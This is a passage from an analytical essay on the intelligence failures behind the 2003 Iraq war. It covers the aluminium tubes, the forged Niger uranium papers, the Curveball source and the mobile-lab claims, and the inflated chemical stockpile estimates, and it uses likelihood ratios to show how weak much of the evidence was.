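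The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which assesses foreign ground weapons, sided with the CIA. It called the tubes poor choices for rocket bodies and thought it "highly unlikely" that Iraq wanted them for that purpose. Its opinion should have counted most on the question of rockets. But the centre's Iraq analyst later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had not known the Medusa rocket's material or specifications, and had read none of the Energy Department's papers. The centre eventually acknowledged that lightweight rockets typically use 7075-T6 aluminium. Engineers who worked on American rockets told the committee that high-strength aluminium was the usual choice for cheap rockets around the world.

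The CIA also had the tubes spun, and in January 2003 it reported that a section of tube had run at 90,000 revolutions per minute for two hours. A corrected report in May said that in 31 tests only one sample had run at that speed without visible deformation, for 65 minutes. Three others went slightly faster and deformed. Energy Department analysts pointed out that a working rotor has to run for years, so it should survive speeds about 20% above its operating speed. When the committee asked why the CIA had not consulted them, the agency's centrifuge analyst replied, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

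The State Department's analysts accepted the Energy Department's technical view, and both agencies dissented on the tubes in the estimate. Before the estimate appeared, the National Security Advisor, Condoleezza Rice, said on television on 8 September 2002 that the tubes "really are only suited for nuclear weapons programs". The Energy Department had been disputing this for 17 months, though the Director of Central Intelligence testified that he learned of the dispute only that September.

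The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. In July 2002 it had listed the Niger deal as one of three possible signs of this. According to the Arms Control Association, one of the department's analysts later told the WMD Commission that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not restarting the programme. Only the State Department rejected the wider conclusion. A reader of the estimate would have seen that nearly all the agencies agreed, but could easily have missed that they disagreed about which evidence to trust.

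### Secrecy, price and precision

Iraq bought the tubes through middlemen and concealed who would use them. The Jordanian company told its supplier that the tubes were for car parts, and a Canadian firm sent the supplier a supporting letter signed by a Bob Abraham. Albright telephoned Abraham in October 2003 and found that he owned the Jordanian company.

Iraq was violating UN resolutions, which barred it from importing such tubes without supervision, whatever it meant to do with them. It therefore had as much reason to lie if it was buying rocket parts as if it was buying centrifuge parts. CIA analysts who followed Iraq's trade told the Senate committee that it used front companies even for everyday goods it could have bought legally. The secrecy was thus about as likely in either case, which in the terms of Bayes' rule means a likelihood ratio close to 1.

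The buyers were, if anything, too open for a secret nuclear purchase. They asked many suppliers for quotations and haggled over the price, which the Energy Department thought more typical of an ordinary military purchase. Albright adds that the Jordanian company's request appeared on an aluminium industry website, whereas Iraq had been much more careful when it bought centrifuge parts before 1991.

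The estimate also treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of a special national project. But Iraq usually negotiated $15 or $16, and an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for similar tubes.

The CIA's best argument was that Iraq had considerably tightened the tolerances, the amounts by which a part may differ from its stated measurements. *Nuclear*, a volume of the Iraq Survey Group's report, documents the change in the rocket drawings. In 1997 the outside diameter could vary by 0.2 mm in either direction. After a committee reviewed the rocket in 2000, a casing could be up to 0.1 mm narrower than 81 mm but no wider. The permitted variation in its mass fell from 150 grams in either direction to 30 grams.

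American rocket engineers agreed that this was excessive, but said the tubes were "perfectly usable" for rockets and that inexperienced engineers tend to ask for more precision than they need. The tolerances were also a poor fit for a centrifuge, since the Energy Department found in August 2001 that several were two to five times looser than it would expect for an aluminium rotor.

Iraq's rockets scattered badly, and the committee had to improve them quickly for Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the feared head of Iraq's military industries. In interviews after the war, people involved in the programme said that members had tightened some specifications mainly to look effective, without much engineering analysis. Iraq wanted the coating and careful packing because earlier tubes had corroded while stored outdoors. Shortly before the war, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had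 followed the paperwork and found that each request to change a tolerance led to a matching request to suppliers.

Part of Iraq's account remains hard to explain. In late 2002 Iraq began making its own tubes to looser standards and tested them successfully in flight, yet it kept seeking more precise ones abroad. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucratic momentum and fear of senior officials. The episode suggests that the rockets never needed such precision, but it doesn't connect the tubes to a centrifuge, and the group found no evidence of work on an 81 mm rotor. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* records the Senate committee's conclusion that even the information available before the war indicated that the tubes were for rockets.

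### How the Niger papers reached Washington

In October 2001 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger planned to send Iraq several tonnes of uranium. In February 2002 the same service supplied what it described as the verbatim text of an agreement for 500 tonnes a year. A third report followed in March. The CIA did not know how the service had obtained any of this information.

The extra detail impressed analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The State Department's analysts were not persuaded, because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's mines and such a large shipment would be very hard to hide. Their argument was stronger, because a detailed report is not necessarily more reliable than a short one, especially when both come from the same unknown source.

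The CIA sent a former ambassador to Niger in February 2002, and he came back thinking there was "nothing to the story". He also reported that a former prime minister had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and had assumed that it wanted uranium, though they never discussed it. Most analysts thought his report made the uranium deal more credible, but the State Department's analysts thought it supported their doubts. Denials by officials in Niger persuaded hardly anyone, since officials who had made a secret deal would deny it too.

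An Italian journalist gave copies of the Niger papers to the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. The journalist's source had wanted 15,000 euros for them. A State Department analyst became suspicious almost immediately. One of the accompanying papers described a joint military campaign against the major world powers by a group of countries including Iraq and Iran, which he found "completely implausible". That paper carried the same odd stamp as the uranium agreement.

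The State Department offered copies of the Niger papers to other agencies on 16 October. Someone from the CIA apparently took a set and filed it in a vault. The CIA's nuclear analysts did not ask for copies because they believed they already had the text. They asked for them only after 13 January 2003, when the State Department analyst wrote to colleagues that the agreement was "probably a hoax". The papers reached them on 16 January. They noticed some inconsistencies but did not recognise the papers as forgeries.

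Twelve days later President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam Hussein had recently "sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". The previous October the CIA had persuaded the White House to remove a similar line from another speech, calling the evidence weak, but nobody at the agency asked for this one to be removed.

### How the IAEA exposed them

The IAEA asked for the evidence on 6 January 2003 and received the papers on 4 February, after the United States had held them for nearly four months. By 3 March, less than four weeks later, the IAEA had told American diplomats that the papers were forgeries.

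The inspectors did not need secret intelligence to find the problems with the papers. According to VOA, they compared the format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. CNN (2003) reported that the president's supposed signature looked "childlike", and that a letter dated October 2000 bore the name of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years, an error that a list of ministers would reveal.

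Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, announced the result to the Security Council on 7 March. According to the United Nations summary, he also said that his inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990, or that it had tried to import aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Four days later, in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), the CIA accepted his conclusion about the papers. The invasion began the following week.

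In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France also believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. On 4 March 2003 the United States learned that France had based this belief on the same papers, so it was not the independent corroboration it had appeared to be. The two matching verdicts on al-Shifa had also come from a single source.

### Uranium claims that did not rest on the forgeries

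The British government had published its claim that Iraq had "sought the supply of significant quantities of uranium from Africa" on 24 September 2002, two weeks before the papers reached the embassy in Rome. It did not name Niger or claim that Iraq had bought any uranium. The Butler Review, a British inquiry that reported in 2004, judged the claim well founded. It said that Britain had intelligence from several sources about the 1999 visit to Niger and did not have the forged papers when it made its assessment.

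Exposing the forgeries therefore did not refute the British claim. Later evidence counts against it more directly. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had led Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991, told the Iraq Survey Group that an Iraqi ambassador had visited Niger to invite its president to Baghdad. Jafar had an obvious motive to deny any attempt to buy uranium. A captured Iraqi embassy letter from May 2001 is harder to dismiss because it was an internal record. It describes how the embassy in Nairobi turned down an offer of uranium, reportedly from the Congo. The Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. The British judgement may have been reasonable in 2002 but still wrong.

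American agencies had other reports, but none of them was strong. A US Navy report from November 2002 said that uranium from Niger was in a warehouse in Benin on its way to Iraq. American officials who visited in December saw what appeared to be bales of cotton, but they had no radiation detector. The report had included telephone numbers for a businessman who was willing to discuss the deal, but nobody called him.

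Even a genuine purchase would have added less than it seemed to, because Iraq already had about 550 tonnes of uranium material, which the IAEA inspected once a year. The CIA made this point when it asked the White House to drop the line in October.

### Would an innocent buyer have bought the same thing?

Evidence of a purchase can show what a state wanted, how much of it, and whether it broke rules to get it, as the evidence about the tubes did for Iraq. But the purpose has to be inferred, and an accuser who already suspects a weapon can usually find a way to make the goods fit it. Some critics thought the CIA had done this and, as Albright puts it, "designed a centrifuge around the tubes".

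A better test is whether an innocent buyer would have bought the same thing, in the same quantity and in the same way. "Innocent" here means innocent of the particular charge. An Iraqi rocket engineer was breaking UN sanctions, but he counts as innocent in this sense because he wasn't building a nuclear bomb.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rocket maker would certainly order tubes with the rocket's exact dimensions and that a centrifuge builder would do so one time in 20. An analyst who had been 90% sure that the tubes were for centrifuges should then be only about 31% sure after learning that they matched the rocket's dimensions. Some probability remains because Iraq might have chosen rocket tubes as a disguise. When Energy Department analysts asked which centrifuge design Iraq would use, the CIA's analyst suggested that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that nobody could say. They may have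 been tricky, but if trickery can explain any specification, no specification can be evidence that the tubes were not for centrifuges.

Analysts can also check whether a suspected buyer is seeking the other items a weapons programme would need. The CIA estimated that Iraq would need 25,000 centrifuges to make enough uranium for two bombs a year. By Albright's count, that would also have required 50,000 end caps and 25,000 each of upper bearings, lower bearings and outer casings. The agencies had noticed the tubes fairly easily, but they detected no orders for these other parts, which a rocket maker would not have ordered.

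Some purchases pass this test easily. In 1990 Iraq obtained about 20 carbon-fibre cylinders from a German supplier and used some of them in test centrifuges. It is hard to think of an innocent Iraqi buyer for those cylinders. But a careful cheat will avoid such goods and buy what ordinary factories buy, so the test will miss some real programmes.

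## Human sources: Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Until 2000, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In their October 2002 estimate, they wrote with "high confidence" that it had them. The change came mostly from Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany whom intelligence officers called Curveball. He invented a story about factories on trucks that made germs and toxins for weapons while evading inspectors.

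### What Curveball described

Janabi arrived in Munich from North Africa in November 1999 and asked for asylum, according to Prados's *The Record on Curveball* (2007). He told the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq had built seven mobile plants, six on semi-trailers and one on a railway car. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he claimed that three of the plants had begun making agent and that he could name six sites and many of the engineers. The CIA's *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003) includes the claims that the crews worked from Thursday night through Friday, when UN inspectors stayed away for the Muslim holy day, and that an accident in 1998 killed 12 technicians.

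The story was easy to believe. In 1995 Iraq had admitted making about 30,000 litres of biological agent before the Gulf War, far more than the 1,000 litres American agencies had thought it might have made. UNSCOM had also found Iraqi military documents that mentioned "mobile fermentation". The Iraq Survey Group later learned that two Iraqi officials had discussed such a system in 1987, but that Iraq had built an ordinary fixed plant instead. Trucks would also explain why years of inspections had found no hidden factories, which made the claim very hard to disprove.

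### From Munich to the Security Council

According to Janabi's account in *Defector admits to WMD lies that triggered Iraq war* (Chulov and Pidd, 2011), BND officers went to a Gulf city in mid-2000 to question his former boss, Bassil Latif. Latif denied that the trucks existed or that the accident had happened. His denial, like those from Niger, proved little by itself, but Janabi's claim that Latif's son was buying weapons for Saddam in Britain turned out to be false. Janabi says that when the Germans confronted him, he immediately replied that if Latif said there were no trucks, there were none. American military intelligence nevertheless kept distributing Janabi's reports until September 2001.

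The BND passed its write-ups to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that handles human sources. The BND would not let Americans question Janabi, saying that he refused to meet them and, on several occasions, that he spoke no English. In fact he gave his account in a mixture of English and Arabic, which the Germans translated into German and the Americans translated back into English. One American officer did meet him, in May 2000, to look for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The officer noticed that Janabi spoke excellent English and had a terrible hangover, but the check for exposure or vaccination was inconclusive.

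Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 of Curveball's reports without checking any of them. One of its officials told the WMD Commission that it was merely a "conduit", and that if analysts believed the information, then the source was validated. But analysts see only the reports. They can judge from these whether a story is consistent and technically possible, but not whether the source was where he said he was.

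The CIA's weapons analysts compared his story with earlier intelligence and found it plausible. They also received several warnings:

- In early 2001 the BND reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him.
- That year two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly used at one site. The analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.
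- In April 2002 another foreign service, which believed much of his reporting, wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of people "we would normally assess as fabricators".

Meanwhile, the agencies dropped their caveats. In December 2000 they cited "credible reporting from a single source" and said they could not confirm that Iraq had made any biological agent. By October 2001 CIA analysts wrote that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents, still on Curveball's word. In the 2002 estimate the agencies attributed their information about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". They also called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible, which few readers outside the agencies would have guessed.

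Doubts grew inside the CIA after the estimate went to press. Tyler Drumheller, who ran its European operations, says the BND's representative in Washington told him over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, writes in his memoir that the German later denied using that word and said he had only warned that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify. Even this milder warning was serious, because Curveball's account was the main evidence for a weapons programme.

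On 19 December 2002 Drumheller's subordinate Margaret Henoch argued at a heated meeting that the CIA should not rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst defended him, and she prevailed largely because the official who had called the meeting regarded her as the "master" of the case. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany wrote that no one had been able to verify his information.

Secretary of State Colin Powell spent days at CIA headquarters trying to strip doubtful claims from his speech. On 5 February 2003 he told the Security Council about an "eye-witness account" of the mobile plants and said other sources had corroborated it. Drumheller says he warned Tenet's deputy beforehand, and Tenet himself by telephone the night before. Tenet and his deputy both deny this. The WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone had told Powell about the doubts.

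### The sources who seemed to confirm him

Three other people had reported on mobile plants, once each. An asylum seeker said in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities, but contradicted himself in October 2003. Another source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. According to the CIA's later summary, he said the units made single-cell protein, which can be used as animal feed, and conceded only that they could be used for weapons.

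The remaining source came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown. He claimed that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon judged him a fabricator, and in May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice. Two months later analysts were using his report again, and it went into the estimate and then into Powell's speech.

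A claim can also seem confirmed when it has only come back by another route, which is known as circular reporting. France's belief in the Niger deal was one example. At a meeting in 2001, several allied services agreed that Curveball's core reporting was reliable, but their agreement added little evidence because they were all judging the same man's story.

A CIA memo of December 2002 listed, among the reasons to believe Curveball, that American contractors had replicated his design and "it works". The arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg questioned that line in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that he concluded nobody had built a mock-up or produced any agent, and that the contractors had apparently made only engineering drawings. Powell showed the drawings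 to the Security Council. In May 2003 the CIA printed them beside photographs of a captured trailer to show the resemblance, so it was comparing the trailer with an illustration of Curveball's story.

Leitenberg also speculated about where the idea began. According to *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006), the UN inspector Scott Ritter told the exile group's leader, Ahmed Chalabi, in 1998 that he suspected Iraq of having mobile laboratories. If the group's source got the idea this way, the defector's testimony that reached Washington began as an inspector's guess. There is no proof of this, and the CIA's post-war investigations found no connection between the group and Curveball himself.

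Curveball's reporting also affected the agencies' assessment of chemical weapons. One CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of their confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" their confidence about biological ones.

### Why detail persuades, and how little it proves

The first reason listed in the December memo for believing Curveball was the "detailed, technical nature" of his reporting. Detail is good evidence only when a liar would have trouble supplying it, but people find it persuasive because they expect a liar to be vague.

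Janabi had no trouble answering the BND's questions. He was a trained engineer who had worked on the seed-cleaning project that he described as cover for the trucks. The BND gave him a chemical engineering handbook to help him communicate, and he still had it in 2011. He said in the interview, which Common Dreams (2011) reprinted, that "any engineer who studied in this field" could have answered the questions.

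Suppose an honest engineer would give a technically sound account 95% of the time and a lying engineer 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a sound account should raise a 50% belief that the engineer is honest to only about 54%. A hundred reports about pumps and tanks from the same engineer would hardly raise it further.

Much of what he described was also true, and the Iraq Survey Group confirmed some of his reporting about colleagues and their ordinary work. But a former employee would know these details whether or not there were any biological agents. Analysts would have learned more from checking the claims that could have exposed a false account, such as the 12 deaths or the entrance for lorries.

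### The two trailers

In April and May 2003 Kurdish and American forces seized two trailers in northern Iraq, each fitted with a steel vessel and other processing equipment. *The search for WMD*, part of the Chilcot inquiry's report on Britain's role in the war, records that the British defence ministry called the first trailer the "most promising find so far". On 28 May the CIA and the DIA announced they were confident the trailers were biological weapons plants. The next day President Bush said, "We have found the weapons of mass destruction."

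The CIA relied partly on Curveball, who had recognised the equipment in photographs. But managers at al-Kindi, the Iraqi company where soldiers had found the second trailer, said the vehicles made hydrogen for artillery weather balloons. Gunners use such balloons to measure the winds that push shells off course. American units generally fill theirs with helium, which is safer, but Iraq probably couldn't get any, according to experts cited by DefenceTalk. The CIA called hydrogen production a "plausible cover story".

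The Iraq Survey Group later examined the same features and read them very differently.

| Feature | CIA, May 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, September 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment to capture and compress gas | Concealed the traces of germ production | Bottled the hydrogen |
| Residue in the vessel | Alkali, perhaps from decontamination | Aluminium hydroxide, left when aluminium, sodium hydroxide and water make hydrogen |
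| Large cooling unit, missing from Curveball's account | An improvement on the older design | Suited to a reaction that gives off a lot of heat |
| No biological agent in samples | Expected, because Iraq had cleaned the trailer | No protein and hardly any phosphorus or sulphur, so probably no germs had grown there |
| No means of sterilising the growth medium | Probably on another trailer, not yet found | One of many reasons the vessel could not work as a fermentor |

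The CIA fairly objected that the trailer was bigger than the usual hydrogen generator and that Iraq could have bought a compact one. But al-Kindi's papers showed that the Republican Guard's gunners had also complained that the trailers were too bulky and too fragile for the field. The design was worse as a germ factory, because operators could not have filled or emptied the vessel completely. The group calculated that even a working reactor of that size would not make enough agent in a week to fill one missile warhead.

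The detail in al-Kindi's papers did deserve weight, because a forger would have had to match facts he could not see. In one letter the company asked for more time because a reactor vessel was late, and the second trailer was indeed unfinished. The dates also fitted intelligence reports on the trailers' construction over the previous ten months. The CIA had also held against Iraq its failure to declare the equipment to the UN, but al-Kindi had listed a hydrogen "production station" in its submission for the December 2002 declaration.

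The group concluded that Iraq had "almost certainly" built the trailers exclusively to make hydrogen. Much earlier, the DIA had sent nine American and British civilian specialists to Baghdad. On 27 May 2003, a day before the CIA's announcement, they reported unanimously that the trailers had nothing to do with biological weapons, according to Warrick, in *Bush’s WMD claim belied report*. CBS News quotes one of them as saying this had been clear "within the first four hours". By August 2003 most of the DIA's own engineering experts favoured the hydrogen explanation, according to OODA Loop (2003). The DIA said it had not suppressed the specialists' report and had passed the findings to the Iraq Survey Group. Holland (2006), in *White House denies report on Iraq WMD*, reported that the White House angrily rejected any suggestion that Bush had known his claim was untrue.

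### How the story collapsed

In September 2003 CIA analysts interviewed Janabi's former supervisors, friends and relatives and learned that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he said the mobile programme began there. His family said he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident in 1998, and travel records later confirmed this. The Iraq Survey Group visited the site with the wall six times. Iraq had built the two-metre-high wall by 1997, and the building behind it had no sign of the doors he had described.

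By the end of October the analysts in Iraq were calling Curveball's reporting "all false". Managers at their headquarters resisted this conclusion for months, partly because they wanted the survey group to finish its work and hoped to question him themselves. When they did, in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The CIA formally withdrew his reports in May, 14 months after the invasion.

In February 2011 Curveball publicly admitted that he had lied. "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime," he told the Guardian, and said he was proud of it. He repeated the admission to the BBC in 2012, according to RNZ's *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs* (2012). The travel records are better evidence that he lied than his confession is, because he is an admitted liar and the motive he gives flatters him. The CIA thought he had wanted permanent asylum.

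### What checking a source requires

An intelligence agency has to establish whether the source could have seen what he describes. It can start with his employer and his travel records, though both would have been hard to reach in Saddam's Iraq. Questioning him directly also helps. If an ally refuses to allow that, the agency can still ask for the interview transcripts, as the CIA did on 24 January 2003, twelve days before Powell spoke. The WMD Commission thought American leaders should have pressed Germany much harder, even if that did some damage to the relationship.

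Nearly every defector wants asylum and dislikes the government he fled, including the honest ones who helped to reveal Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991. A motive to lie is therefore a reason to check a source rather than discard him. Henoch had noticed that Curveball's reports improved considerably over time, then dwindled once he had the German equivalent of a green card, which was more telling than motive alone.

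Corroboration has to be independent and bear on the claim in dispute. Henoch made this point too, arguing that the evidence in Curveball's favour showed only that he had been to the places he described. A second witness to the germ production would have been far stronger evidence, provided that the witness had not heard about it from Curveball, an exile group or a newspaper.

Finally, when a source proves unreliable, the warning has to reach everyone who used his reports. Defense HUMINT did not attach its notice about the exile group's man to his original report, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise an unnamed source as the person it concerned. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings on Powell's speech without realising that one of the claims came from that source. The service has since begun reissuing such reports with the warning attached.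 But in 2005 the agencies still had no electronic record of which sources had been used in which finished papers and briefings, so they could withdraw a bad report without knowing which officials had already relied on it.

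## Satellite pictures and missing records: Iraq's supposed chemical stockpile

Curveball's story made analysts readier to believe that Iraq had nerve gas, but they based their belief in a chemical stockpile mainly on satellite pictures and Iraq's own records. The pictures showed tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots, and analysts inferred that Iraq was making chemical weapons again. The records did not account for all its old chemical weapons, so analysts inferred that Iraq had kept some. Every agency accepted the chemical section of the October 2002 estimate, including the two that dissented on the aluminium tubes.

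### The tanker truck

In the late 1980s and during the Gulf War, a distinctive tanker truck, the "Samarra type", regularly accompanied Iraqi shipments of chemical weapons. American analysts took it for a decontamination vehicle, meant to wash away any agent that leaked. In 2002 they saw one at a small, secured storage area in the Al Musayyib Barracks, a Republican Guard site. Cargo trucks came and went. Then the activity stopped, the tanker left and somebody levelled the ground, which could have hidden traces of a leak. Iraqi officials had also tried to stall UN inspectors at the same barracks in 1997.

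Analysts picked out similar signs at about 11 sites. The WMD Commission reconstructed the reasoning that followed:

1. Samarra-type trucks were visiting suspect sites.
2. The trucks meant that Iraq was moving chemical munitions.
3. There were so many movements that Iraq must already have distributed chemical munitions to its forces.
4. To have so many to distribute, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

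Only the first step was an observation. The last two added no evidence, so the argument failed if the trucks were carrying water for some ordinary purpose.

Ordinary shells and rockets can also catch fire, and a depot that moves them needs a water tanker nearby. A State Department analyst later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the vehicle could serve as a fire-safety truck. A DIA analyst said nobody knew whether Iraq still used it for chemical weapons. The original report on Al Musayyib had noted that levelling the ground is also a common fire precaution.

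The analysts had learned the signature from cases in which they already knew that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. They also needed to know how often the tanker was present when Iraq was moving conventional weapons. Suppose it was present for 90% of chemical shipments and 60% of conventional ones. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, so seeing the tanker should raise the estimated probability of a chemical shipment from 10% to only about 14%.

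After the war, the American imagery agency re-examined the Al Musayyib pictures using interviews with the site's former commanders. It concluded that they showed "conventional maintenance and logistical activity rather than chemical weapons". Analysts had also thought they saw security typical of the Special Republican Guard, which they believed protected banned weapons, but at least one source said the men were doing miscellaneous jobs around the depot. The Iraq Survey Group searched the two sites where the signs had seemed strongest and found no chemical munitions at either.

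### More trucks or more pictures?

The number of truck movements mattered as much as the trucks, because analysts used it to infer that Iraq had resumed production. They believed the movements had increased from March 2002, but the United States also expanded its satellite coverage of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites that month.

Until 2000, American satellites over Iraq had mainly supported the aircraft patrolling the no-fly zones. In 2001 and 2002, the number of pictures they took to search for banned weapons more than doubled. If a tanker is parked at a depot one day in ten throughout the year, a satellite that photographs the depot on 20 days will catch the tanker about twice, and one that does so on 50 days will catch it about five times. An analyst who counts only sightings will think that activity has more than doubled.

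Analysts can correct for an increase in satellite pictures by dividing the number of sightings by the number of pictures, or by comparing only sites that satellites had already been photographing regularly. Neither method would have helped much at Al Musayyib. Nobody had previously linked the barracks to chemical or biological weapons, so satellites had not photographed it regularly and there was no record of a normal month there. Some analysts also did not know that the coverage had changed. The commission found that the extra pictures could account for some or all of the apparent increase in Iraqi activity, but it did not establish that activity had stayed level.

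### Chlorine, castor oil and a doubtful chemist

In the estimate, the agencies also judged that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to support weapons production. They pointed to a rebuilt plant at Fallujah that made chlorine, which can be used to treat water or to make ingredients of chemical weapons. They calculated that imports and three other plants already met Iraq's civilian needs, so they suspected the extra chlorine was for weapons. The Survey Group instead found a nationwide chlorine shortage. Many of Iraq's chemical plants were running at less than half capacity because of technical problems and poor maintenance.

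The word "primarily" did not reflect what the analysts believed. After the war, they told the Senate committee that weapons were not the main reason for the expansion. The DIA had proposed deleting the word before publication but did not think the disagreement important enough for a footnote.

Several human sources claimed that Iraq was making chemical agents again, but analysts considered none of them highly reliable. One was an Iraqi chemist who also claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognised this as absurd but accepted his claim that Iraq had learned to keep VX from decaying. The CIA later judged him a fabricator.

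Another source said that a castor oil factory could produce sarin, a nerve agent. Castor beans yield a different poison, ricin, so the analysts assumed that the factory could make both. The error could have been a sign that the source was unreliable, but the analysts corrected the report to fit what they already expected. Such corrections are sometimes reasonable when a source lacks technical knowledge.

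### How inspectors calculated what was missing

UN inspectors worked rather like auditors. For each type of weapon or ingredient, they tried to establish a balance:

unaccounted for = made or imported − used, destroyed or handed over

An error in any of these figures changes the result, and when the totals are large, even a small error can make it look as if there is an arsenal.

UNSCOM could not account for about 550 artillery shells filled with mustard, an agent that blisters the skin and lungs. It considered the mustard still usable in 1998, so the shells would have been dangerous if Iraq had kept them. But they amounted to only about 0.5% of the chemical munitions Iraq had used in the 1980s, and an army could easily lose track of 550 shells during an eight-year war.

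The gap could also grow without anyone finding a new weapon. In July 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi air force document indicating that Iraq had used far fewer chemical munitions against Iran than they had thought, so it might have more left. Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors keep the document, which made analysts think it was incriminating.

After Hussein Kamil, the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in August 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made more of the nerve agent VX than it had declared and had learned how to store one of the ingredients for long periods. In June 1998 American tests found traces of decayed VX on fragments of an Iraqi missile warhead, although Iraq still denied ever filling weapons with it. The inspectors therefore had good reason to distrust Iraq's figures.

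But the traces were evidence of what Iraq had done before 1991. In December 2000, American agencies judged that mustard was the only agent likely to have lasted long after the Gulf War. To have usable VX in 2002, Iraq would have needed to make more or find a way to preserve what it had. The evidence for new production was mostly the trucks, and the claim about preservation came from the chemist whose reliability was in doubt.

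**Growth media** are the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Inspectors compared Iraq's imports with what its hospitals and laboratories could plausibly have used, and asked what had happened to the rest. This was one of their better calculations, because Iraq was concealing that it had used growth media to make biological weapons, though it had done so before the Gulf War.

If the other figures are right, an accounting gap shows the most a state could be hiding, not the likely amount. Missing weapons may have been fired, lost, miscounted or destroyed without documentation, and gaps in records of AI chips could have similarly ordinary causes.

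American analysts sometimes supposed that Iraq had kept more weapons than were unaccounted for. They estimated that it had up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles, though UNSCOM could not account for just nine, two of the 819 Scuds that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union and seven that Iraq had built. The analysts told the Senate committee that they had allowed for missing components, but they had no estimate of how many were missing. Their estimate also did not mention Kamil's statement that Iraq had destroyed all its Scuds. The Survey Group found that Iraq had kept none.

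By the mid- to late 1990s, UNSCOM had begun to doubt that Iraq still had stockpiles, according to Ellen Laipson's article for the Arms Control Association. American analysts tended to be more suspicious of Iraq than the inspectors were, although they relied heavily on the inspectors' information.

### From 10 tonnes to 500

The agencies' estimates of Iraq's stockpile changed little for years and then rose sharply.

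| Date | Source | Estimated stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | DIA | 10 to 100 tonnes, including ingredients |
| December 2000 | Joint assessment | 100 tonnes or less |
| December 2001 | Joint estimate on missiles | Up to 100 tonnes |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | At least 100 tonnes, possibly as much as 500 |

The highest figure in the older assessments had become the lowest in the new one. The old range was based mostly on more than 1,500 tonnes of chemicals that UNSCOM could not account for. These were precursors, from which Iraq could make poison gas. In 1998 the CIA had calculated from the missing precursors that Iraq could have had up to 200 tonnes of mustard. Such estimates described what Iraq could have made, but were little evidence of whether it had done so.

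In a footnote, the agencies explained that the upper figure of 500 tonnes was roughly what Iraq had held at the time of the Gulf War, and that it took account of how few missiles and other means of delivery Iraq now had. The figure was therefore a limit on what seemed practical. Because of the trucks, analysts then came to believe that Iraq's stockpile had grown towards that limit, with "much of it added in the last year".

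No intelligence report described a stockpile of this size. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that his colleagues had calculated the upper figure "very poorly". He did not dissent, because the lower figure was longstanding and he thought "up to" 500 tonnes was plausible. With that wording, the agencies avoided saying anything definite but still gave a very large number to people deciding whether to go to war.

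In a follow-up memorandum in November 2002, the agencies admitted that they had "almost no information on the size, composition, or location" of the stockpile. They still repeated the same range in another estimate in January 2003.

### What had happened to the weapons

In 1991, Iraq at first hid part of its chemical arsenal because it expected the inspections to be brief and ineffective. After an especially intrusive inspection in late June, it secretly destroyed the hidden weapons. It also destroyed most of the records that could have proved the weapons were gone, according to a CIA review quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of political scientist Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). When Iraq later told the truth about the destruction, it could not provide convincing proof.

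The Survey Group interviewed 30 of about 60 leading Iraqi chemical weapons scientists, and all 30 denied working on chemical weapons since 1990. Their denials alone would prove little, but they were consistent with the condition of the factories and the failure to find any new weapons. The CIA came to agree in a review entitled "Iraq: No Large-Scale Chemical Warfare Efforts Since Early 1990s", which is covered in an appendix to a report by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2006).

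Between 2004 and 2011, American forces in Iraq recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions from the 1980s. An American assessment from April 2006, which the document archive The Black Vault obtained, covers those recovered since May 2004, including an artillery shell for sarin.

These finds show that Iraq still had chemical weapons on its territory, and that UN inspectors had been right to keep asking about missing shells. Some people also cite them as proof that the estimate was right, but weapons left over from the 1980s are not evidence for the agencies' claims that Iraq was producing several agents and had made much of its stockpile within the past year.

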